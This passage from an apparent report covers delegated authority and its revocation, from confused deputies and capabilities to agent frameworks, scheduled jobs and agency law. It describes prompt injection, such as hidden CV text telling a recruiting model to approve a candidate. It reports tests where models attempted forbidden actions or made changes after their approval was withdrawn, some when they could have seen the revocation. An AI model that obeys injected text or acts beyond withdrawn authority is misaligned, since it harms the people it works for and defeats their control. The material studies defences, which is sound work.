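The remaining defence is to give standing services no general authority. If Tymshare had allowed the compiler to write only to STAT, the bills would have survived, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Karp says that least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs, has nothing to do with the confused deputy. That seems right about the cause of the problem but too dismissive of how least privilege can limit the damage. The company could replace the service account's general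 right to buy with a separate permission for each job, in this case 300 euros a week at one supplier until the agent's grant ends. Somebody would then have to maintain these permissions, and a useful job would fail whenever they forgot to renew one.

### Whether capabilities are enough

Miller and colleagues argue that one common kind of attack can't occur if naming a resource always conveys the right to use it, because a requester then can't direct the deputy (the program acting on the request) to a resource that the requester has no right to use. Access control lists can't work this way, because the requester supplies the name and the list supplies the right. Miller and colleagues also warn that a deputy holding several access rights can still go wrong if it tries each of them until one works.

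In 2026 Karp asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie replied that a programmer can easily build one by putting the deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client choose from it. Miller answered that a deputy is safe if it designates resources only by using capabilities, but that many normal deputies don't meet this severe restriction. Miller expects most of those deputies to be safe anyway, though this argument can't prove it.

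A more fundamental objection comes from Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of the problem, using a small model programming language. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every location the attacker wants to change:

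- The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written the final value there directly.

Under this definition, capabilities stop Hardy's attack but not all attacks. In one counterexample, the deputy reads a number from a location that the attacker can change and copies it to one that the attacker can't. In another, it writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. The attacker never names the protected location, and the deputy uses its own capability for it, so a capability system allows the writes.

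The purchasing company could easily have such a deputy. Suppose a reordering program has a capability to buy toner from one supplier, and orders 20 boxes whenever a stock file shows none left. After 17:00 on Friday, the purchasing agent can't buy toner or name a supplier. If the agent can still edit the stock file, it can enter a zero, and the program will order the toner.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack in their model if the deputies start with no way to write to the locations under attack. They call this restriction extremely strong. It would rule out the reordering program, which exists to buy things that others are not allowed to buy.

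Their alternative is to track where data comes from. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write a value to a protected location if its label is too low. If the system tracks only copying, it stops the copied number but can miss the choice between 41 and 42, because the deputy makes that choice without copying the attacker's value. Full tracking also labels the choices a program makes, and Rajani and colleagues prove that it stops every attack their definition covers.

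Full tracking also stops useful work, rejecting two of the paper's five harmless example programs. Some outside influence is legitimate. For example, if a compiler charges by the length of the source code, a user's code has to affect the bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers exempt parts of a program from the check, so someone has to choose the exemptions correctly.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a confused-deputy attack. Karp's definition excludes the stock-file trick because the agent never designated the supplier or the goods, but the company still gets 20 boxes of toner it doesn't need. Since the trick works even with a perfect capability system, the company has to control who can edit the data its standing programs rely on, as well as who can send them requests.

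Rajani and colleagues' model doesn't include revocation. To apply it after a grant ends, the company would have to label each value with the grant under which it was written, and then decide which old values to trust. It would make no sense to reject an accurate stock count from Thursday just because the agent that entered it has since lost access.

### Language models as deputies

The reordering program at least has a fixed place for data and treats whatever it finds there as a number. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts how the text continues. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an old weakness of databases, which would run a command that an attacker typed into a web form. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data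 separately, so the database never interprets data as a command.

Language models do not separate instructions from data in this way. If a recruiter's model reads a CV with hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, it may do so. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. Developers can train models to prioritize their real instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

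Tracking the origin of data is difficult here as well, since any word the model reads may influence what it writes afterwards. A cautious system would have to treat everything the model writes after reading a supplier's web page as coming from the supplier. David C recommends a similar rule, which came from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the purchasing agent would lose its right to buy as soon as it compared prices, so another program would have to place the orders from a short form with fixed fields.

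A model can also act on an expired request that it reads in text. Suppose the purchasing agent leaves a note on Friday that reads "order 20 boxes of toner every Monday". The next week's agent finds the note and places the order under its own new grant. Only the note remains from the old grant, and every check on the new agent's authority succeeds. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. Here they could keep the order within the new grant's limits, but they couldn't detect that the request came from the old one.

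### What agent frameworks check

A model may produce a bad request, so it matters how the surrounding software handles it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked only for a default check that compares the actual values in each tool call with a policy and refuses the call if anything is wrong.

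| Product | Default controls | Values it accepts from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | which tools exist, and usually the format of the values | any in the right format |
| LlamaIndex | which tools exist | whatever the model supplies |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | permitted actions, and the scope of the access key | amount, currency, customer and others |

None of the three had such a check. Developers can add one, and Stripe's servers, which the audit didn't cover, may check more. But by default, an agent allowed to issue refunds can choose the amount and the recipient, within any limits the access key sets.

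Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated shop and a fixed tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, as did LlamaIndex in a companion test. Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list.

In a related test of 27 models, attackers disguised their instructions as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action 60 per cent of the time, and the 15 flagship models did so 19 per cent of the time. Some models always attempted it, and at least one never did. Mellafe Zuvic wrote all the attacks in the main benchmark, so other attacks might produce quite different rates.

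ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. The prepared attempts had revealed that an earlier version mistakenly accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount of money. A computer treats any comparison with that value as false, so the amount never counted as over the limit.

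*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of products. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the four prevented confused-deputy attacks by default. They work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, but their LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's. They also note that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system.

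A gate like ScopeGate would still need changes to enforce the Friday deadline. It checks the tool, the permitted values, the amount and a key that prevents duplicate actions, but not whether the grant is still valid. Its policy also has to stay fixed throughout a conversation so the model can't influence it. If a conversation runs from 16:30 to 18:00 on Friday, the agent could keep buying for an hour after its grant ends. The company could fix this by putting the end time in the policy and checking the current record of grants before each call.

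Even then, the Monday order would go through, because the scheduler sends it to the ordering system without using the agent or its gate. The ordering system has to check the grant, which it can do only if the scheduler sends the grant's number with the order.

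## Scheduled and queued actions

Even if every order includes the number of the grant that authorized it, the company has to decide when the ordering system checks whether that grant is still valid. Suppose a purchasing agent creates a job on Thursday to place an order every Monday, and its grant ends on Friday. If the system checks the grant only when the job is created, the order can repeat for years. If it checks each Monday just before ordering, the first order fails.

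Any action that happens later than the request for it involves four choices: when the check happens, whose identity the action uses, whether it has an end date, and who inherits it when its owner leaves. People often make these choices without noticing, by accepting their scheduler's defaults.

### Whose identity a job uses

Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix systems, keeps a list of jobs for each user and runs them under that user's account, so a job can do whatever the user is allowed to do when it runs. If an administrator withdraws the user's access to a price file at 17:00 on Friday, Monday's job can't open the file. But a job that opened the file at 16:59 on Friday can keep writing to it through its file descriptor. Most scheduled jobs finish within minutes, but one that never exits could keep the file open for months.

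Some AI assistants also run jobs in their owner's name. Anthropic offers cloud scheduled tasks, which are saved prompts that Claude Code runs at set times. Each task belongs to one person's account, and its code changes, Slack messages and other actions in connected services appear as that person's work. By default, a new task can read from and write to every service its owner has connected. A task that only needs to compare prices may therefore be able to send messages in its owner's name.

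On GitHub, where programmers store code and run automated jobs on it, each scheduled job is associated with a user account, called its "actor". According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a user who changes a project's default branch (the main version of its code) becomes the actor for its scheduled jobs. Someone can therefore take over a job unintentionally while doing routine maintenance. The job's content can also change, because each run uses the latest code on that branch. A job that a manager approved in March may do something different in June under the same schedule.

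Running the Monday order under a service account avoids using the wrong person's name, but only by hiding who requested the job. It would be better to give the job its own identity, with permission to place only that order.

### Checking when the job runs

Kerberos, a login system for computer networks, has long had a method for jobs that wait in a queue. Programs in a Kerberos network prove their identity with tickets from a central server. Neuman (2005), in *Kerberos V5*, points out that a waiting job needs a ticket that will be valid when it runs, but that a valid ticket in a queue gives thieves more time to steal it. The solution is a postdated ticket:

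1. When submitting the job, the user asks for a ticket with a later start time.
2. The server issues the ticket but marks it invalid, and every service must reject it in that state.
3. After the start time, the job sends the ticket back to the server. If someone has reported it stolen, the server refuses to validate it.
4. Otherwise the server validates the ticket, and the job can use it.

The second check is for theft, so it doesn't establish whether anyone still wants the job. A company could presumably cancel a job by reporting its ticket as stolen, but someone would have to remember that the job existed.

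Short-lived credentials can also stop jobs that people do want. In Solaris, Oracle's version of Unix, a user's credentials last eight hours by default and can be renewed for up to a week, which can prevent jobs from running at arbitrary times (Oracle, 2014). Solaris therefore stores separate credentials for scheduled jobs, so the jobs can run without exposing the user's long-term key. This fix is sensible, but it means an administrator can't infer how long scheduled work will last from the eight-hour limit on logins.

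In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp call for a check each time an agent executes an action. They call an action a "ghost execution" if valid credentials still authorise it after its purpose has ended. If the company closes its office in June and nobody cancels the Monday order, every delivery to the empty building will be a ghost execution. They also accept that no design can remove the race between using a grant and revoking it. If the office manager cancels the order just as the scheduler sends it, either message may arrive first.

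Current AI assistants repeat some checks at run time. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, Claude follows a saved prompt, but that prompt can't count as approval for actions during the run. A second model normally allows or blocks those actions, and some wait for the owner's decision. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, in which case it pauses until its owner has reviewed the action.

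Under such a rule, somebody might have to approve the Monday order 52 times a year, which is manageable, but an hourly job would need 8,760 approvals. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests tire people into granting broad "remember my approval" permissions. Such a permission would return the company to a single check at the start.

### Jobs with no end date or owner

A schedule in cron's standard format has five fields, for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. It has no field for an end date. GitHub and Claude Code both use this format, so a job for "every Monday at 09:00" runs until somebody intervenes or a separate rule stops it.

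These separate rules vary a lot. GitHub disables scheduled jobs in a public project after 60 days without activity in the project. This stops jobs in abandoned projects, but a forgotten job in an active one can run indefinitely. Recurring tasks within a single Claude Code session expire after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. For tasks that need to continue for longer, Anthropic recommends other schedulers, including its cloud tasks. ChatGPT has a "Never end" setting, though it may pause inactive tasks. It may also create a weekly finance update when a user connects a financial account, even if the user never asked for one.

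Asking users for an end date probably doesn't help much. The blog post *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* argues that people who want something done every week expect to keep wanting it, and will say to leave it running. The post has no data, but the claim seems right, and it is a reason for setting a default end date that the owner has to extend.

Whether a job survives its owner's departure can depend on how an administrator removes the owner. On GitHub, removing someone from an organisation doesn't stop the jobs for which that person is the actor, but suspending or deleting their account does. An employee who leaves the company but keeps a personal GitHub account can therefore remain the actor for the company's jobs.

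Anthropic's cloud tasks stop more easily. If the owner's connection to GitHub has lapsed when a run is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. On business plans, an administrator can stop everyone's scheduled tasks with one switch, including tasks people still need.

ChatGPT comes closer to a proper handover. A user can share a task, and a colleague who accepts it gets a separate copy that runs with the colleague's own permissions and connections. The original remains, so someone still has to delete it. Deleting the shared link prevents new copies but leaves existing ones running.

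### Five conditions at the moment of effect

A check on Monday morning is useful only if it covers more than the service account's own right to buy. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro sets out what a service should establish at the effect frontier, and calls the method commit-time authorization. The service must find one complete justification that meets five conditions:

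| Condition | Meaning | For the Monday order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live grant | a permission for this exact effect is in force | the office manager has approved the order and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | the facts behind the permission still hold | the supplier's price list is the one the manager saw |
| Ready dependencies | every step that must come first is complete | the finance department has confirmed the budget |
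| Exact match | the request is the one that the permission covers | the supplier, goods, amount and address are the same |
| Eligible path | the sender may still act by this route | nobody has cancelled or replaced the scheduled job |

The check proceeds as follows:

1. The scheduler sends the order, together with the numbers of one or more approvals that might justify it.
2. A checking program, CommitGate, obtains signed statements about the conditions from the systems responsible for them, such as the approval service. The agent can't write or alter these statements.
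3. CommitGate looks for one approval that meets all five conditions, and refuses the order if there is none.
4. The ordering system checks again and places the order in a single indivisible step.

The last step is necessary because somebody may withdraw the approval just after CommitGate accepts it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on three small services, checking the resource again shortly before each write still let through nine of 12 unauthorised writes, including every case in which the authority ended after the check. Services that checked and wrote in one step refused all 12 unauthorised writes and completed all 12 legitimate ones.

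All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the office manager approves the Monday order on the basis of price list 7, and the supplier then issues price list 8. A second manager approves the order at the new prices but later withdraws. The first approval is still in force, and the second one names the current price list. A system that checks each condition separately could take the live grant from one and the current price from the other, and place an order that nobody now approves at today's prices. In symbols, where J is an approval and c a condition:

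required: ∃J ∀c (J meets c)

too weak: ∀c ∃J (J meets c)

The first line means that a single approval meets every condition, while the second means only that each condition is met by at least one approval, not necessarily the same one. Santos-Grueiro constructed this kind of failure for the tests rather than finding it in a real product. As with Zhu and Wang's sufficient sets, one complete approval is enough even if another has lapsed.

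When one system holds the approvals and another places the orders, checking the approval and placing the order cannot be a single indivisible step. Instead, the approval service issues a reservation that the ordering system can use once, for this exact order, before a set time. Withdrawing the approval after the service has issued the reservation may not stop the order. If the reservation lasts τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the order can still go through up to τ + 2ε after the service issued the reservation. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 12 seconds.

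CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler check using the same evidence, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. The harder part is deciding which facts to include. Santos-Grueiro gives a computer-checked proof that every effect in the model has a valid justification, provided that all effects pass through the protected service and the policy lists every fact that matters. If nobody lists "the office is still open" as a premise, the supplies will go to the empty building. A premise can also be too broad. In one test, each approval depended on an entire record staying the same, so the system refused valid changes after somebody edited an unrelated field.

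### Approvals that failed in practice

Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories about three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The developers have fixed all the reported faults. In 12 cases nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover. One product showed the user a command with some of its arguments missing and then ran the full command. Another stored a permission for one exact command and applied it to the same program with different arguments.

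In the other five cases, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. One product ran a script whose content differed from what the user had approved. In the case most like the Monday order, a product carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy that used to allow it. The fix checks the policy when a central program delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves time for the policy to change before the action takes effect. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that such faults occur in real products but not how common they are.

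It would be simpler if the agent noticed a withdrawn approval and stopped by itself. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, with the instruction to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agents got no signal, a factual notice, or a tool with which they could look up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed its task through an unauthorised effect:

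| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

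Notices worked well for GPT, Sonnet and Fable and less well for the other two models. But 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change before a notice could arrive, so those 12 don't show that it ignored a notice. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models often didn't check it.

In many of the runs without a signal, the model could not have discovered the change, so going ahead did not show disobedience. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, the ordinary reading tools would have revealed it. GPT still made the unauthorised change in eight of those 14 runs, and Gemma did so in 13.

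A notice to the agent wouldn't stop the Monday order, because no model is involved when the scheduler sends it. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in LangChain's approval feature, where a model requests an action, a person approves it later, and the software carries it out without consulting the model again. In tests where the facts changed during the wait, all 28 writes went through without authority. With CommitGate's checks added, the software refused all 28 in the matching runs.

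Companies that judge their agents by completed tasks could easily miss such failures. On three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, four of the models always completed the task after a late revocation. The official scoring program gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database with the expected one.

Refusing an effect doesn't have to waste the work behind it. In another experiment, agents fixed a software bug and then lost their permission to publish the fix. With the check in place, GPT, Sonnet and Fable published nothing to the live system in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, they instead published the fix to a test system, which they had separate permission to do.

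### A standing delegation for recurring work

A check of the purchasing agent's grant at execution stops the Monday order, so the office manager has to authorise it again if the office still needs supplies. Authorising each week's order separately would be tedious.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that divides recurring authority into two levels. The upper level is a standing delegation, signed by the owner, which names the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The standing delegation only allows the system to create a short-lived task delegation for each run, and cannot itself be used to buy anything. Each task delegation may cover less than the standing one but never more.

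Before each run, the system fetches the owner's current rules and ties the new task delegation to that version. A rule change therefore applies from the next run, and no one has to find and edit the scheduled job.

Suppose the office manager signs a standing delegation on Friday for one order of up to 300 euros each Monday, for four weeks. On Monday at 09:00 the system creates a ten-minute credential for a single order. If the manager adds a rule on Wednesday that limits spending on supplies to 200 euros a week, the next Monday's 300-euro order fails.

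AgentBound also compares the owner's rules with the delegation and with the supplier's description of the action, and applies the strictest verdict. If the supplier raises the price to 350 euros, the order exceeds the delegation, and a manager's approval isn't enough to allow it. Someone has to sign a new delegation with a higher limit.

The Monday order would cost very different amounts under these designs:

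| Design | Orders after Friday | Cost in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check only when the agent schedules the order | 52 | 15,600 euros |
| Check each Monday that the service account may buy | 52 | 15,600 euros |
| Seven-day limit on the job, with no later check | at most 2 | 600 euros |
| Check each Monday that the agent's grant is valid | 0 | 0 euros |
| Four-week standing delegation from the office manager | 4 | 1,200 euros |

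The seven-day limit allows two orders if, as in Claude Code, the job runs one last time when it expires.

A standing delegation's final expiry date matters as much as its short-lived credentials, as with a refresh token. If the owner never changes the rules, a ten-year standing delegation would be little better than a job with no end date. The purchasing agent also shouldn't be able to sign a standing delegation that lasts beyond Friday at 17:00, or it could approve its own Monday order. Kaul and colleagues haven't yet published any test results, so the case for AgentBound rests on its design.

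### When the checking service is down

Checking every order when it runs makes the company dependent on the checking service. If that service is down on Monday at 09:00, the ordering system has to either refuse an order that may be valid or place it without checking it.

Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing by default. They allow exceptions for emergency access, safety-critical systems and other cases where refusal would do more harm, if someone has designed and justified the exception in advance. CommitGate also refuses when evidence is missing. Santos-Grueiro didn't test what happens when a checking service fails, so there is no measurement of how much useful work this policy would prevent.

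Suppose the service is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, at random. If the ordering system blocks the Monday order during outages, a wanted order fails about once every two years (52 × 0.01 = 0.52 a year). If it lets the order through, an unwanted order is placed equally rarely and costs about 156 euros a year on average, compared with 15,600 without any check. Even a check that lets orders through during outages is therefore worth having against accidents.

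The calculation fails if outages aren't random. Anyone who can overload the checking service every Monday morning, or block the ordering system's connection to it, can get all 52 orders through. Proceeding when the check is unavailable is also a poor policy for large payments, where a single mistake may be expensive. For a nightly backup, proceeding is usually better, because one unauthorised backup to the usual place does little harm and a missing one may be impossible to replace.

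The company can also let the ordering system rely on a recent confirmation. If the service confirmed the approval at 08:30 and failed at 08:50, the system could accept that confirmation until 09:30. This is in effect a one-hour lease, and with a weekly order it puts at most 300 euros at risk. It helps only with short outages, and only if the system checks the approval before an order is due.

If the ordering system rejects the order, the scheduler may keep it and try again. The order is then a queued action and needs a fresh check before it goes out. The company also has to decide what happens to missed runs. After a three-week outage, a scheduler that makes up every missed run would order 900 euros of supplies in one morning. Claude Code's session scheduler avoids this by running a task only once if it missed several runs while the agent was busy. That works for office supplies but not for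 payroll, because a company that misses three weekly payrolls still owes its staff three weeks' wages.

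## Contracts and other promises to third parties

The company must pay for printer maintenance under its contract whether or not its scheduler is running, just as it must pay its staff. On Friday evening it can revoke every credential and delete every job that the purchasing agent created, but it will still owe 400 euros a month for a year.

The defences against the other leftover effects all refuse a request before it goes through. They don't work against the maintenance supplier, because it has had an enforceable right to the money since Thursday and doesn't need to send a request that the company could refuse.

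To be useful, a contract has to outlast the authority of whoever signed it. Otherwise, a supplier could lose a customer whenever a purchasing manager retired, and would have little reason to hire an engineer or offer a discount in return for a 12-month commitment that could end at any time.

### What an agent may sign, and until when

An agent's actual authority depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants, so the principal doesn't have to spell out every step. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes the Restatement's rule that actual authority also covers acts the principal's words imply and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The casebook's example is an instruction to fix a car's brakes, which presumably covers ordering the parts but not opening a laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

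The maintenance contract is somewhere between the two. The company gave the agent five days and 10,000 euros, which suggests it had short-term purchases in mind. But firms often buy maintenance by the year, and 4,800 euros is within the cap. If the instructions didn't mention contract length, a court could reasonably decide either way.

The American Law Institute lists several ways in which actual authority can end:

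- The principal and agent agree on an end, such as Friday at 17:00.
- The principal revokes the authority, or the agent gives it up. This takes effect when the other one has notice of it. The principal can normally revoke early even after promising not to.
- Circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the company announces on Wednesday that it is closing the office, an agent that knows this shouldn't sign a printer contract on Thursday.
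- Either of them dies, or a company that is principal or agent ceases to exist.

A "power given as security" is an exception. Suppose a lender receives the power to sell the company's van if the company doesn't repay a loan. The power protects the lender, so the company can't revoke it unless the two have agreed otherwise. It ends when the company repays the loan. A purchasing agent should probably never be able to grant such a power, because the power would remain in place after the agent's own authority ended.

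### Why a supplier may rely on authority that has ended

A supplier sees an order from an account the company opened, with the company's name and delivery address, but can't see the company's instructions to the agent. If the company's own words or conduct lead the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, the agent has apparent authority, and its contracts bind the company. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that in both cases the belief must be traceable to the principal.

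Under the Restatement, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. If the purchasing agent has ordered toner from the same supplier every day since Monday, an order at 17:30 on Friday will look the same to the supplier as the earlier ones.

The rule is older than software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A husband had let a trader believe that his wife could buy on his credit. Her actual authority ended when he became insane, but she kept ordering from the trader, who did not know of his condition. The court made the husband pay. He had done nothing wrong, but he had created the trader's belief and nobody had corrected it.

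Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, bases the rule on good faith and the prohibition of inconsistent behaviour. A company that has presented an agent as its buyer shouldn't be able to deny the agent's authority when a purchase turns out badly.

German law reaches a similar result more formally. Under section 170 of the Civil Code (English version published by LawEuro, 2021), authority declared to a third party remains in force towards that party until the principal notifies it that the authority has ended. Under section 171, authority that the principal announced publicly lasts until the principal revokes the announcement in the same manner. So if the company names its purchasing agent on a supplier portal, it should withdraw the name on that portal. Neither rule protects a third party that knew, or should have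 known, that the authority had ended.

A company that buys abroad may not know which country's rule applies. A German provision, translated on the blog Conflict of Laws, lets the principal choose the law that governs the agent's authority if the agent and the third party know of the choice. The company could therefore name the governing law in its message to suppliers about the Friday deadline.

### Contracts made before and after the deadline

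These rules give different results depending on when the agent signs and what the supplier knows:

| What the agent does | Actual authority | Does the contract bind the company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs on Thursday, within its instructions | yes | yes, for all 12 months |
| Signs on Thursday, ignoring a one-month limit that the supplier doesn't know about | no | probably, through apparent authority |
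| Signs on Friday at 17:30 with a regular supplier that doesn't know about the deadline | no | probably, through apparent authority |
| Signs on Friday at 17:30 with a supplier that knows about the deadline | no | no, unless the company approves it later |

An agent that breaks the one-month limit violates its duty to stay within its actual authority. If the agent were human, the company could claim its loss from them. A program has no money, so the company bears the loss unless it has a claim against whoever supplied the program.

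If the agent sends an offer at 16:55, its authority ends at 17:00 and the supplier accepts at 17:10, the company probably has a contract, because the agent had authority when it made the offer and the company didn't withdraw it. In common-law countries the company can normally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts, but German law generally holds the company to its offer for a time. Open offers therefore belong on the list of things to check before 17:00, as do contracts that renew automatically unless somebody objects.

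The company can also bind itself by accident after the deadline. If it knows that the 17:30 contract was unauthorised but still lets the engineer service the printers and pays the first invoice, a court may well conclude that it has approved the contract, which lawyers call ratification. An accounts program that pays every invoice on time could make ratification much easier to prove.

### When the agent is a program

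A program is at best an agent by analogy, and legislators have mostly avoided the problem by treating programs as their users' tools.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without an individual's review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or read the terms. An electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model laws for international trade, counts the act among the laws influenced by its model law on electronic commerce.

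UNCITRAL addressed automated contracts more fully in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The official text and guide from UNCITRAL (2025) cover both programs with fixed rules and AI systems that may respond differently to the same input. Three of its rules matter most here:

- A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the program did.
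- The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the program for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- Under an optional rule, the other party can't rely on an action if the program's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The optional rule would help if the agent ordered 10,000 boxes of toner for an office with two printers, since the supplier should notice the mistake. It would do little about the maintenance contract, because a 12-month term is normal and gives the supplier no reason to suspect a mistake.

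The model law doesn't specify what happens when a program keeps running after its user's permission has ended. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a contract at 18:00 on Friday because somebody forgot to switch it off. To decide whether the company was still using the agent, the guide suggests considering who deployed it, who controlled its settings, who benefits from the action, what the contract is for, and how the parties normally deal with each other. The user needn't know about each operation. Most of these factors favour attributing the contract to the company. But the guide also says that the attribution rule isn't meant to displace the law of agency, so a supplier that knew about the deadline would still have a weak case.

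Countries have been slow to enact the model law. UNCITRAL (2025) recorded no enactments of it in 2024, and UNCITRAL (2026) lists only enactments of other model laws for 2025. The status table that UNCITRAL (2026) published in September 2026 has no column for it. The commission is still working on the subject, and a note from UNCITRAL (2026) describes an effort to compile the provisions of its electronic commerce texts, including the model law.

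Lawmakers have made more progress on the basic rule that automated contracts are valid. In May 2026 the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which recognises contracts between a program and a person or between two programs. The act replaces the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system", the wording of a 2005 UN convention. It takes effect on a date that the government proclaims. It contains no counterpart to the 2024 rules on attribution and unexpected actions.

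The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade also authorises automated contracting, according to an article in the International Chamber of Commerce's digital library. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the model law as a way to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts.

### What courts have decided

The best-known decision on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had no right to reverse them.

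Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing it. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. The same approach would be much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers can't anticipate individual contracts and may never have heard of the company that uses it. UNCITRAL considered a rule about a user's state of mind for its model law but left the question to judges.

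Blycha and colleagues point to two North American decisions from 2024. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered compensation. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the claim that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The court didn't need to decide whether software can be an agent, because the alleged agent was the company.

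None of these cases involved a program that kept making contracts after its authority had ended. Courts seem likely to hold the company to such contracts if the supplier had no warning, but they could do so on the basis of apparent authority, attribution, or the fact that the company's system sent an order. The basis they choose affects what the company must prove to avoid the contract. It is also unclear what counts as notice when the supplier also uses a program. If the company sends a message saying that its program's authority has ended, and the supplier's software files it without showing anyone, a court would have to decide whether the supplier knew.

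### Revocation that reaches the supplier

Blycha and colleagues propose a system meant to close this gap, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It combines the technical withdrawal of credentials with a legal record that other companies can check. In the purchasing case it would work like this:

1. The company registers its agent in an independent registry, which identifies the company as the legal person behind it.
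2. The agent receives a credential with limits and an end date. Any sub-agent's credential derives from this one.
3. Before making a contract, the supplier's system checks the credential and the company's instructions behind it.
4. When the company revokes the agent's authority, AULA invalidates every credential derived from it. It also sends the revocation to the suppliers' systems, which then refuse to deal with the agent or its sub-agents.
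5. A log records when the authority ended in law and when the agent actually stopped, so the company can measure the interval between them.

Blycha and colleagues accept that revocation doesn't by itself end apparent authority. They propose a contract between the company and each supplier, which can require the supplier to check credentials and can make a revocation count as notice from the moment AULA records it. A supplier that ignores a failed check would then struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the agent.

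A supplier that hasn't received the revocation can still rely on the credential until it expires. With the 24-hour credentials from the purchasing case, that could be almost a day after the revocation. Suppliers outside the system are a bigger problem, because a registry entry counts as notice to them only if legislation makes it so. A sub-agent without a valid credential could still make contracts with any supplier that doesn't check.

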